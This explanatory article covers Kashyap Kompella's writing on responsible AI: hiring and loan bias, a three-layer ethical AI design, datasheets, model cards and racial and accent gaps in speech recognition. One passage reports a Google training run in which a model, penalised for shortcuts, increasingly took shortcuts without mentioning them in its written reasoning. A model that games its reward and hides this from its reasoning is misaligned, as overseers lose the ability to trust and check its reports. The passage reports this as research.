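# Kashyap Kompella on responsible AI in companies

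## Who Kompella is and whom he advises

Kashyap Kompella is an Indian technology analyst who advises companies on artificial intelligence (AI), including how to use it fairly. He founded and runs RPA2AI Research, an advisory firm in Bangalore, and writes short columns for trade magazines whose readers mostly buy or manage software. Since 2019, many of those columns have covered responsible AI, the practice of building and using AI so that it is fair, explainable and safe, and someone is accountable for its effects. His main pieces on the subject are a layered design for ethical AI applications (2019), a column on bias in speech recognition (2020) and a later guide to auditing AI systems.

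### Responsible AI in a hiring department

Kompella uses "ethical AI" and "responsible AI" to mean the same thing. In *The Need for Explainable AI in Speech Technology*, a column he wrote for Speech Technology after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he lists the core principles as fairness, accountability and transparency. He argues that the first two depend on the third. People can't settle a complaint about unfairness or decide who should answer for a mistake unless they can tell how the system reached its output.

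Kompella uses hiring as an example in a December 2020 column, which opens with an applicant who emails a CV, makes the shortlist, takes a test, has an interview and then receives a polite rejection. Suppose the company uses a machine learning model to shortlist applicants. Such a model is a program that learns patterns from past examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The company trains it on records of earlier applicants and whom it hired, and the model then scores each new CV. Suppose also that the model rejects one in twenty of the qualified men and one in five of the qualified women.

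Kompella defined algorithmic bias as repeated errors in machine learning models that create unfair, or even illegal, outcomes. The definition appears in *Architecture of Ethical AI Applications*, his August 2019 article for the magazine EContent, which The Tilt also carries. The word "repeated" is important because a hiring model that lost good candidates at random would be a poor tool, but its errors would not fall mainly on one group.

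He thinks developers rarely intend such bias, and he describes several ways it can arise. The data may reflect existing inequality, as the records of a company that hired few women would. A company may use a model outside its intended scope, such as choosing engineers with a model built for choosing sales staff. Or the developers may have picked the wrong architecture.

Kompella's definition leaves open what counts as an error. A model that faithfully copies a prejudiced recruiter makes no errors when judged by the company's own records. It errs only against an outside standard, such as who would have done the job well, and the company usually cannot check that because it never employed the people it turned away. Kompella's remark about unequal data comes close to this difficulty.

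AI governance is the set of rules, roles, records and checks a company uses to control its AI systems. For the hiring model, somebody has to decide which jobs the company may use it for, keep a record of the data behind it, compare the results for men and women, and have the authority to switch it off. Kompella notes in TechTarget's *How to audit AI systems for transparency and compliance* that New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit by an independent third party when AI is used in employment matters.

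Kompella also writes about explainable AI, meaning methods that give reasons for a model's output in a form people can use. He asks, "Explainable to whom?" A rejected applicant wants to know what in her CV counted against her, while the engineer who maintains the model wants to know how it works inside. He reserves the word "interpretability" for the engineer's kind of understanding. He concedes that complex neural networks tend to outperform simpler methods that people can follow more easily. In many fields, he writes, companies have shelved AI pilot projects because they lacked transparency, and have preferred simpler statistical tools. He gives no figures for this, but he typically argues this way, presenting an ethical failing as something that also stops a project from going into use.

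### From software reviews to AI advice

Kashyap Kompella is an industry analyst. According to his author page at the trade magazine *Document Strategy*, he advises large organisations on technology strategy, implementation plans and the choice of vendor. Industry analysts study a technology market, compare its products and sell their findings to people who have to choose between them. Analyst firms earn their money from report subscriptions and consulting. Some of it comes from buyers and investors and, at many firms, some comes from the vendors whose products they review.

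Kompella came to this work through the software business. He was a practice head at Wipro, a large Indian IT services company, then a senior advisor at the consultancy Information Services Group and a research director at Real Story Group, an analyst firm that evaluates marketing and workplace software. Thinkers360's *Kashyap Kompella*, a profile he seems to have written himself, describes Real Story Group's reports. From 2012 to 2017 he was lead analyst on its collaboration software report, which ran to 400 to 500 pages and which the firm revised several times a year. Other reports covered marketing automation, mobile platforms and digital media storage. They described the technology, reviewed the vendors and told buyers how to select and install a product. His later writing on AI also addresses managers who have a decision to make.

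He has also tried to build AI products. In 2011 he co-founded GreenVeda, a start-up that made three prototypes in 15 months, including an image recognition app for hair salons. The start-up failed, but he credits the experience with teaching him to separate hype from what the technology can do.

RPA2AI Research followed in January 2018. RPA stands for robotic process automation, software that takes over repetitive office work. According to Analytics Insight's *Kashyap Kompella, CFA*, a promotional profile from February 2020, the firm specialises in AI due diligence for venture capital firms, private equity companies and corporate mergers and acquisitions departments, examining an AI product before a client invests in the company behind it. Two months after the founding, Kompella had a 25-point framework for this work. He reasoned that sellers often label other technologies as AI, or add an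 AI component that is not central to the product. The firm also acts as a part-time chief AI officer for large organisations, and by 2020 it had begun working with governments and industry bodies on AI policy. Most of its customers were outside India.

In October 2020 RPA2AI spun off a second business, AI Profs, which began as a lighter form of consulting. *Kashyap Kompella*, a short biography from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), says AI Profs' mission is to spread AI education and to train the workforces of companies and public bodies.

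TechTarget's *Kashyap Kompella* lists his degrees as a bachelor's in electrical engineering, a Master of Business Administration and a master's in business law. He earned the law degree in 2011, the same year he took a diploma in intellectual property with a dissertation on how to value patents. In 2017 he earned the charter of the CFA Institute, a qualification for investment analysts. He is also an AI auditor certified by ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation that writes audit criteria for AI systems. This training is good preparation for seeing AI as a risk that a company has to document and control, and he compares an internal AI audit team to the internal auditors of a finance department.

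Kompella generally relies on other people's measurements when he writes about bias, and his record is not that of a research scientist. For example, the figures in his Speech Technology article *Mitigating Bias in Speech Recognition Systems* come from researchers at Stanford and Georgetown universities. He selects the research, explains it in plain language and makes a recommendation, so his advice depends on the quality of the research he picks and how well he uses it.

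### Columns, books and talks

Within a few years, Kompella published work on responsible AI in several outlets with different audiences. Speech Technology's *Biographical Information* lists more than twenty of his columns for the magazine.

| Outlet | Main readers | Period | Writing on responsible AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EContent | Managers in digital publishing and marketing | 2019 | The design for ethical AI applications; a guide to "emotional AI" |
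| Information Today (column "AI Ethicist") | Librarians and other information professionals | March to July 2020 | What AI ethics is; datasheets and model cards; ethical dilemmas |
| Speech Technology (column "Interact") | Buyers and makers of voice software | From 2019 | Privacy, unequal accuracy, explainability, voice cloning |
| BusinessLine On Campus | Indian management students | October 2020 to October 2021 | "Fighting against AI bias" (March 2021) |
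| TechTarget | Corporate IT managers | About 2025 | The audit guide |

Kompella's Information Today columns formed a short course on AI ethics, and Thinkers360 summarizes each in one line. The first, in March 2020, covered what AI ethics is and why it is needed. The May column covered tools: the datasheet, which records how a dataset was made, and the model card, which records what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. The July column was about trolley problems, thought experiments in which a person must choose who comes to harm.

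Kompella began with the basics for the students who read BusinessLine On Campus. In November 2020 he turned a definition of machine learning by Tom Mitchell, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, into questions for a manager: what decisions the software needs to make, what data to collect and how to evaluate the results. Four months later he introduced bias, observing that people have prejudices and can take in only so much data, so one might expect a machine to be more objective.

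Mitchell's definition helps explain why that expectation can fail. If women are 10 percent of the applicants, a hiring model that misjudges half of the women and none of the men is still right 95 percent of the time, so a manager who evaluates it by overall accuracy will be satisfied with it.

Kompella follows the industry's troubles more closely in his Speech Technology columns. In December 2019 he wrote about smart speakers after the press reported that employees and contractors of Amazon and Apple had listened to users' recordings. Other columns cover language software that caters only to English and the difficulty speech recognition has with atypical speech. When generative AI arrived, with systems that produce text, images or sound on request, he sorted its problems into ethical concerns, new risks and unsettled law. One of his examples in *Generative AI and Speech Technology: Proceed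 with Caution*, written for Speech Technology in about 2023, is software that removes a customer support agent's foreign accent during a call. He asks whether this increases or reduces bias, but does not answer. He concludes that buyers should plan for the problems and vendors should build in guardrails against misuse.

Most of his advice similarly concerns what a company can do internally. *Voice Cloning Using Artificial Intelligence Is a Pandora’s Box*, published in Speech Technology in 2024, is an exception. Fraudsters had begun to imitate relatives' voices on the phone, and Kompella feared that others would imitate politicians in a year when 64 countries were due to vote. A cloned voice also lacks the visible flaws that can reveal a fake picture. He called for regulation and enforcement, audio watermarks from AI developers, and public awareness campaigns, none of which a single customer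 can arrange.

He gives customer service managers more practical advice. In Speech Technology's *What Should You Do About GenAI in the Contact Center?*, he observes that companies wary of letting a chatbot talk to customers may be more open to giving one to their own staff. The chatbot could look up company documents before answering, but he warns that it will still sometimes produce plausible falsehoods. In *Generative AI’s 6 Paradoxes for Customer Service*, he recommends regularly auditing AI-generated answers and letting customers opt out of data collection.

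In *Voice AI Is Fueling Serious Investment Interest*, a June column for readers who manage customer relations, Kompella (2025) makes the case for investing in voice AI. He cites an estimate that the market grew by 25 percent in 2024, to $5.4 billion, and a fall in the cost of processing an hour of speech from between $2 and $5 to a few cents. His caveats concern humour, strings of letters and numbers, subtle emotion, security, integration with other systems and customers' rising expectations. They do not include unequal accuracy between groups of speakers, the subject of his column five years earlier.

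The investment column had a different purpose and left out the ethical questions, but that doesn't show that he had lost interest in them. In the TechTarget guide, which seems to date from late 2024 or 2025, he asks auditors to test for bias, and in 2025 he co-wrote a book called *AI Governance and Regulation*. He had earlier co-written books introducing AI to business managers (2019) and to lawyers (2024).

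Ethics takes up a similar share of his talks. The keynotes on his Thinkers360 profile run from 2019 to January 2021 and deal mostly with automation, marketing, jobs and the future of business. Only the last, "Ethics of AI: Current State, Challenges and Way Forward", is devoted to ethics. He gave it to professors of science and engineering on a training programme run by India's council for technical education and an engineering college in Jammu, and told them that people are "right to be excited about AI but wrong to ignore AI Ethics". Also in January 2021, he told the technology writer Mike Kavis in an interview that people should stay constantly in the loop and review what a system produces, and that good governance helps to prevent both bias and failed AI projects.

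### What his firm sells

According to TechTarget's author page, RPA2AI advises paying clients on AI governance, audits and ethics, so Kompella has a commercial interest in much of what he recommends. He opens the audit guide by calling audits an essential part of AI strategy for any organisation that buys or sells AI. The byline beneath the guide describes RPA2AI as a technology industry analyst firm and does not mention its audit work.

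The firm also benefits from enthusiasm about AI, because investors pay it to examine AI companies and will do so only as long as they want to buy into them. Welcoming AI while warning against neglecting its ethics suits both lines of business. That alone doesn't justify rejecting the message, but it is a reason to check it against other evidence.

Some of his advice would earn him little. A company can fill in a datasheet without a consultant, and in the audit guide he tells businesses they can set up their own audit team. The claim that every organisation needs an audit deserves more caution, and the evidence for it should come from people who do not sell audits.

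## A three-layer design for ethical AI applications

In a piece of fewer than 600 words on The Tilt in August 2019, Kompella tried to turn four principles (fairness, accountability, transparency and trust) into a plan that software developers could follow. Academics, lawyers and technologists were already discussing the principles. Kompella applied them to the architecture of an AI application, which he divided into a data layer, a model layer and a governance layer.

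The article's one brief example is an algorithm that rejects your loan application and can't provide a reason. Kompella uses it only to illustrate the model layer, but a loan is a good way to try out the whole design. Suppose a self-employed tailor applies for a small bank loan, and a model the bank trained on its past lending rejects her application.

### The tailor's loan in each layer

Kompella begins with data because people create or choose it, and so have a duty to collect, label and use it with care. In the tailor's case, the trouble could start when she leaves the monthly salary box on the bank's form blank because she has no salary. When the engineers prepared the training data, they filled such blanks with the most common salary in the column, so the model learned about self-employed people from incomes they never earned. Anyone who inspected the data closely would find this. As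 with rejected job applicants, though, the records would not show how the people the bank refused would have done if accepted.

He also expects models to lose accuracy in use, as unusual cases turn up, new biases emerge or circumstances change. He therefore says users should be able to report errors, and developers should retrain the model on what they learn. He suggests keeping a human in the loop. For example, a loan officer might look at the tailor's bank statements, overrule the model and send the correction into the next round of training. This catches only the mistakes that somebody notices, so an error may go uncorrected if the applicant leaves without complaining. An officer who distrusts the self-employed will also introduce that bias into the model through the corrections.

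For the model layer, Kompella recommends exploring whether explainable methods are feasible, but he does not say what a company should do if they aren't. An explanation of the tailor's rejection might include her salary, which would help an engineer find the blank field. But it would cover only her case, so the bank still would not know whether it rejected self-employed people more often than salaried people with similar finances.

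The governance layer starts with a central repository of models and their descriptions, so that departments can reuse each other's work and follow the same standards. Kompella adds version control for models, datasets and decisions. With those records, an engineer could find the version that rejected the tailor and run her application through the previous one. If the earlier version approves her, the update probably caused the rejection, and the bank can restore the earlier version while it investigates. Restoring it doesn't help the people the new version has already rejected, but the bank can find them in the log of decisions. If every version rejects her, the engineer learns only that the model is consistent, not whether the rejection was right.

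Governance also includes education. Kompella observes that many people idealize AI and believe it makes better decisions than humans. A loan officer who believes this will confirm whatever the model recommends, so the human review in the data layer depends on this education.

The three layers address some of the causes of bias that Kompella lists better than others. Careful data work addresses the inequality in past records. His only safeguard against using a model outside its intended scope is the descriptions in the repository, and the repository also makes models easy to reuse. For example, the bank's model for salaried mortgage customers could end up being used to assess tailors. He proposes no check for a badly chosen architecture. He also doesn't tell companies to compare a model's results for different groups before release, although that is the most direct way to find the repeated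 errors he defines as bias.

### Datasheets and model cards

Nine months later, in the second part of "Getting Started With AI Ethics", Kompella recommended datasheets and model cards, which fill some of these gaps. His Thinkers360 profile describes them as practical tools, and their inventors explain what goes in them.

The datasheet comes from electronics, where it lists a component's operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for data. Their questions fall under seven headings: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. One question is what information is missing from individual records and why, and another is whether the data represent the larger group they come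 from. Honest answers from the bank would disclose the blank salaries and the absence of refused applicants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) asks for more detail about blanks, including why the engineers filled them instead of deleting the records. It also recommends that no training dataset enter a company's registry without a datasheet.

Gebru and colleagues refined their questions over about a year and tested them with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. The researchers also wanted people to write datasheets by hand, since the work is meant to make them think about what they are collecting. But datasheets take time, can expose a company to legal risk, and don't prove what a dataset contains. Finding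 bias often requires demographic labels, which a dataset's creators may lack because of privacy concerns. A bank that never asks about ethnicity, for example, will have trouble finding out whether its data disadvantage an ethnic group.

A model card covers the finished model in one or two pages. Before it, as *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains, developers mainly compared models by their scores on a whole test set. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed nine sections:

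| Section | What the bank would record |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, and which version it is |
| Intended use | Small personal loans, and the kinds of lending for which nobody should use it |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect its accuracy, such as type of employment |
| Metrics | The error rates it reports, and the score an applicant needs for approval |
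| Evaluation data | The applications it used for testing, and why it chose them |
| Training data | The past loans, or at least how they divide between groups |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Possible harms, and what the bank did about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the tests, and further testing needed |

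Combinations of groups matter because separate figures for each group can hide a problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company employed many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. A bank could make the same mistake by checking its results for women and for the self-employed, but not for self-employed women.

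Mitchell and colleagues tried the card format on two models. The card for a smile detector showed that it wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than it did other people. The other card covered a service that scores online comments for toxicity. Its first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth did better. Some users ran into the fault before the developers corrected it, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a card at launch might have exposed it sooner. They would extend the method to speech recognition by comparing word error rates between groups.

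A card's quality depends on the people who fill it in. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that any standard format will soon prevent misleading cards, and they also recommend outside audits. Cards are popular. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations for each founding paper and notes that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, has adopted the cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 of them and lists tools for producing new ones, including a generator from the US Census Bureau. This popularity doesn't show that banks complete the cards well. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, guidance from a body that brings companies and civil society groups together, warns that documentation is hard to establish without cooperation across teams, especially when nobody outside the company requires it.

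Even a good card may not reach the tailor. Partnership on AI notes that people whose credit scores come from a model are less likely to know that such records exist. The bank faces a different problem. *Metadata Representations for Queryable ML Model Zoos* (2022) points out that computers can't easily process or retrieve the question-and-answer format. If the bank discovered the faulty salaries, it would want a list of every model trained on them, and a repository of written answers might not produce one. Kompella's central repository would need searchable fields for the dataset and model version alongside the text.

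### When the stated reason is wrong

Explanations have a weakness that better records cannot cure: the reason a system gives may differ from what drove its decision. A made-up loan model, small enough to check by hand, shows how. Every applicant starts with 50 points. The model adds 30 for a favoured postcode and 5 for an income above $40,000, and it approves anyone who reaches 75:

score = 50 + 30P + 5I

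P is 1 for a favoured postcode, I is 1 for a high income, and each is otherwise 0. The postcode determines the outcome in every case, because applicants with a favoured one score at least 80 and the rest score at most 55.

The bank could not read the formula this way in a large neural network. One remedy is to build a simpler model that imitates the network, and to take the reasons for decisions from that model. Suppose the simpler model uses only income, and nine in ten applicants have either both advantages or neither. It will then match 90 percent of the real decisions. The tailor has neither advantage, so the bank tells her that her income was too low. She earns more the next year and applies again from the same address, but she scores 55 and the bank rejects her again.

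The bank could have caught this by changing the stated reason and running the application again. Raising the income doesn't change the decision, but changing the postcode reverses it. This test works without seeing inside the model, although it is harder when several inputs act together and changing one alone has no effect. The bank could also use a short points table from the start, so that the calculation itself explains the decision, though the decisions might be less accurate.

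A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, but this easier solution is less promising than it seems. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which developers penalized the model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to earn a good grade without doing the task properly. They accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

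In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a page of notes on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the answers increased by 26 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

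The run was small and wasn't part of a production model, so a bank can't use its percentages to estimate how often its own system would leave something out. But the results suggest caution about training a model to give acceptable reasons. If a bank penalised every mention of postcodes, its model might still rely on them without mentioning them. Even at the start of Google's run, the model didn't mention about one in nine of the shortcuts it used. Written reasoning can give an investigator a lead, but the bank should still test whether changing the inputs changes the decision.

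### Choices the design leaves to the company

Kompella calls removing algorithmic bias a core tenet of ethical AI, but his article does not say which definition of fairness a company should use. The choice affects who gets a loan. For example, a lender might have 1,000 salaried applicants, of whom 800 would repay, and 1,000 self-employed applicants, of whom 500 would. In each group, its model approves 90 percent of those who would repay and 10 percent of those who would not.

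| | Salaried | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 720 | 450 |
| Approved, would default | 20 | 50 |
| Approval rate | 74% | 50% |
| Defaults among approved loans | 2.7% | 10% |

The model wrongly refuses the same share of good borrowers in both groups. Mitchell and colleagues note that this satisfies a definition called equality of opportunity. The model also wrongly approves the same share of bad borrowers in both groups, so it meets the stricter equality of odds. Yet a salaried applicant is far more likely to get a loan than a self-employed one. Only 500 of the self-employed applicants would repay, so to approve 740 of them as well, the bank would have to lend to at least 240 people who would default. A model card can display all these figures, but someone at the bank has to decide which should be equal.

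Someone also needs the authority to stop a release. Kompella explains that a company can return to a stable version if an update behaves unexpectedly, but does not say who decides this or how bad the results must be. Salesforce's *Ethical AI Practice Maturity Model* (2024), which describes how a company's ethics work develops in four stages, includes a firmer rule: "Poor ethics metrics block launch". For the loan model, that would mean agreeing on a maximum gap between groups before the test results come in, and naming a manager who can hold back the release if the gap is larger. The staff who care most may lack that authority. Salesforce observes that many ethics teams began with employees who raised concerns on their own initiative.

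The design fits least well when a company uses a supplier's model. Kompella wrote for organisations that could inspect their training data, retrain the model and restore an old version. A bank that sends loan applications to a supplier's language model may not be able to do any of this. Mitchell and colleagues accept that training data may be confidential, and ask suppliers to disclose at least how the data is distributed across groups. Partnership on AI cites a related proposal in which AI service providers complete records for their customers to examine. These records cover the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins.

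Suppliers now publish long safety documents, but a lender needs different information. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The bank could not infer from a good result in any of those areas how the model treats a self-employed tailor. To find out, it has to test the model on its own loan applications, compare the results by group, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. The bank can keep its own log of inputs, model versions and decisions. It can roll back to an old version only if the supplier keeps that version available, so it would need to settle that in the contract.

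A company can also put controls around a model it can't change. In *GRAILS*, a 2025 paper from the International Institute of Information Technology Bangalore, Kulkarni and Ramanathan found that concrete software architectures for ethical compliance were still lacking, six years after Kompella asked what one would look like. They write that developers often leave ethics until a late compliance audit, when corrections are costly or impossible. They describe three ways to add ethics to existing software: rebuild the system, modify it, or install safeguards beside it. A customer who can't change the model can only do the third.

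Kulkarni and Ramanathan's own safeguard intercepts requests for data. It scores how far to trust the user and how sensitive the data are, then masks, encrypts or withholds individual cells, rows, columns or whole tables. The bank could use such a filter to keep an applicant's caste or religion out of the data it sends to the supplier. They demonstrate the system only for privacy, which does not guarantee a fair decision. If the tailor's postcode stays in the file, the model may still infer much of what the bank removed.

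## Unequal error rates in speech recognition

Kompella's 2019 article listed several causes of bias. His August 2020 column for Speech Technology, "Mitigating Bias in Speech Recognition Systems", concentrates on skewed training data. A speech recognition system learns to turn sound into text from recordings paired with transcripts. He argues that if most of the recordings come from one group of people, the system will work well for that group and less well for others, however large the dataset is.

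Kompella recommends that training data include different accents, spoken variants of a language and the pronunciations of non-native speakers. He also recommends that the teams building the systems be varied, because people with similar backgrounds may share blind spots. He warns that these problems will become more urgent as companies use speech recognition in recruitment, where the stakes are high and the laws are strict.

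Engineers measure mistakes in a transcript with the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose a job applicant says in a recorded interview, "I led a team of six nurses on the night ward and we cut waiting times by a third overall." The software writes, "I let a team of six purses on the night ward and we cut the waiting times by third overall." It got two words wrong, left out "a" and added "the", so the word error rate for this 20-word sentence is 4/20, or 20 percent. The rate counts all four errors equally. The extra "the" is harmless, but an employer who searches the transcripts for "nurses" won't find this applicant.

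### The study behind the column

Kompella's evidence comes from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* by Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. The Stanford and Georgetown researchers ran recorded interviews through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The 73 Black speakers lived in Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a rural community in North Carolina. The 42 white speakers lived in two parts of California. The researchers matched 2,141 short clips from each group by length and by the speaker's age and gender, then compared the systems' transcripts with those of human experts.

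The average word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. All five systems had higher error rates for Black speakers. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had rates of 27 and 15 percent, and Apple's, the least accurate, had 45 and 23 percent. Black men had the highest average rate, at 41 percent. Koenecke and colleagues also counted the clips with an average error rate above 50 percent, on the assumption that such a transcript is unusable. These made up 23 percent of the clips from Black speakers and 1.6 percent of those from white speakers.

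Kompella reports these results correctly, as an error rate "about twice as high" and as 23 percent against less than 2 percent. But he writes "up to 23 percent", although the figure is not a maximum. He also leaves out the 50 percent cut-off, so his readers can't tell that "unusable" was the researchers' assumption rather than the judgement of people who had tried to use the transcripts.

The researchers then looked for the cause. Speech recognition systems of the time generally combined an acoustic model, which links sounds to words, with a language model, which predicts which words are likely to follow each other. Either could have produced the gap. The systems' vocabularies included 98 to 99 percent of the words each group used, so vocabulary was not the problem. The researchers could not inspect the companies' language models, so they tested three public ones, including OpenAI's GPT-2.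 These were worse at predicting some features of African American English, such as "he a pastor" for "he's a pastor". On average, though, the Black speakers' wording was easier for them to predict, partly because those speakers had used fewer different words.

In the most direct test, the researchers used 206 short phrases that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said, word for word. The systems still made about twice as many errors for the Black speakers, which points to the acoustic models. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the likely cause was too little audio from Black speakers in the training data. This was an inference, because they did not examine the companies' training data or retrain a system on a different mix, but Kompella presents it as something the study demonstrated.

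They also acknowledged that region could explain some of the gap, since all the Black speakers lived in the East and all the white speakers in California. The Rochester speakers, who used few features of African American English, had a median error rate of 20 percent, close to the Californians'. Dialect therefore seems to matter more than race itself. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) removed the regional difference by using only speakers from the Pacific Northwest. In its 2022 tests of four commercial systems, the average error rate was 20 percent for African Americans and 15 percent for white speakers. This gap is smaller, but the 16 participants read from word lists, which are easier to transcribe than conversation.

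The 2020 study covered only two groups, and Kompella guessed in his column that results would be similar for other ethnic groups. In their experiment, Scott and colleagues found error rates of 23 percent for Mexican American speakers and 21 percent for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, both higher than for white speakers. This supports his guess only weakly, because each group had just four speakers.

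### The gap in 2025 and 2026

The 2020 figures describe systems that companies have since replaced. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine newer models that anyone can download. For ethnicity they used about 26,000 recordings of Americans speaking the same set of sentences, and for accent a separate collection of volunteers reading aloud. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine models. Indian accents had a higher error rate than American ones in all nine as well. Four of the models show how much the gaps vary:

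| Model | Black speakers | White speakers | Indian accent | US accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 (OpenAI) | 10.2% | 9.4% | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (Alibaba) | 8.5% | 2.8% | 7.8% | 5.8% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B (NVIDIA) | 11.7% | 4.9% | 7.2% | 5.8% |
| Granite-Speech-8B (IBM) | 12.1% | 7.6% | 12.9% | 10.6% |

Alibaba's model has the lowest error rate for Black speakers of the nine models, but it makes three times as many errors for them as for white speakers. In a 1,000-word interview, that would mean about 85 errors for a Black speaker and 28 for a white speaker. The ratio in 2020 was just under two, but the recordings are too different to show that the disparity has grown. A company that compares products should look at both the error rate for each group and the ratio between them, since a model can have a ratio close to one because its error rates are high for everyone.

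The results fit Kompella's guess about other groups less well. Asian and Hispanic speakers each had lower error rates than white speakers in six of the nine models. Belonging to a minority does not by itself predict a higher error rate, so a company has to measure each group separately.

The gaps in error rates between accents have mostly persisted as developers train larger models on more speech. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. On each of eight datasets, it tracked the difference between a standard accent, American or southern British, and the accent with the highest average error rate. The difference averaged between 9 and 26 percentage points, depending on the dataset, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight. Some speakers also had higher error rates with newer systems. On one set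 of simple sentences, the error rate for people with a Nkore accent, from Uganda, was 65 points higher with a 2023 system from Meta than with an earlier one from OpenAI.

*ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) cites an analysis of 8,740 hours of Indian lectures in English, which found that accuracy differed substantially by gender, region and speed of speech. The differences are larger for speakers of India's own languages. In *Voice of India* (2026), Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues tested 14 systems on phone conversations in 15 Indian languages, with more than 36,000 speakers. Average error rates ranged from about 4 percent in the northern district of Nainital to 44 percent in Mannarakkat, in the southern state of Kerala. The best system overall, from the Indian company Sarvam, had an error rate of 5 percent for Hindi and almost 25 percent for Maithili, a language of northern Bihar. One of OpenAI's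 systems had an error rate of 296 percent for Gujarati, which is possible because added words count as errors. An Indian employer who tested a product only in Hindi would learn little about how well it works for applicants from Bihar or Kerala.

### Bias that more data would not remove

Kompella equates bias with making more mistakes for some speakers than for others, and he blames the difference on a shortage of those speakers' recordings in the training data. Missing data is probably a large part of the problem in speech recognition, but developers can also widen the gap in error rates at later stages. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of the research, lists annotation, modelling, evaluation and deployment as other stages where harm can arise.

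Companies often shrink a model before release to make it cheaper to run. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed layers from the part of a speech system that processes sound. After each cut, they used the same recordings to retrain the component that connects this part to the language model. Removing two layers lowered the overall error rate from 21.6 to 21.1 percent but raised the rate for Black speakers from 27.2 to 28.1 percent. A company that looked only at the average would have released the smaller model. After they removed eight layers, the gap in error rates between Black and Asian speakers had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points. Because the recordings stayed the same, scarce data can't explain why the gap grew, though it may explain why there was a gap to begin with.

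OpenAI's Whisper models can also add words that nobody said. Ginjala and colleagues found that the largest of the three versions they tested was the most accurate overall but the worst on Indian accents. About half of its errors on those accents were added words, often a phrase repeated over and over. Pauses can cause similar errors. When the researchers inserted a silence a quarter as long as the recording, the smallest version's error rate for African accents more than quadrupled, while its rate for Canadian accents barely changed. Applicants pause to think in interviews, so an employer should include pauses in any test of the software.

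These cases still fit the first half of Kompella's claim, since one group gets more errors than another, but a well-known case from American health care does not. Hospitals used an algorithm to find patients who needed extra help with complex illnesses. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's future health costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But as *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* explains, hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* classes this as label bias, the use of a biased stand-in for what the model should predict.

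Suppose two patients are equally ill and each needs $10,000 of care a year. One receives all of it, but the other lives far from a clinic and receives only $6,000 worth. A model that predicted both bills without error would still rank the second patient as less in need. Adding a million more patients' bills, including those of many more Black patients, would only make its predictions of unequal spending more precise.

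*Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that correcting the algorithm by replacing cost with a better target measure would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The corrected algorithm was also more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, but the evidence comes from one algorithm at one medical centre.

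A hiring model that copies a prejudiced recruiter's judgments could score applicants' answers unfairly even if speech software transcribed every answer perfectly. Equal word error rates wouldn't reveal this bias.

### Evidence for the two remedies

More varied speech data reduces the gap. Collecting enough recordings of every accent takes a lot of time and computing power, according to Communications of the ACM, so developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023), researchers used software to pick out African American English from a larger pool of recordings. Fine-tuning on that speech reduced the disparity by 38.9 percent. Southwell and Ward, in *Tackling Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, report that fine-tuning cut the accuracy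 gap between Black and white tutors by around a third and improved the results for both groups.

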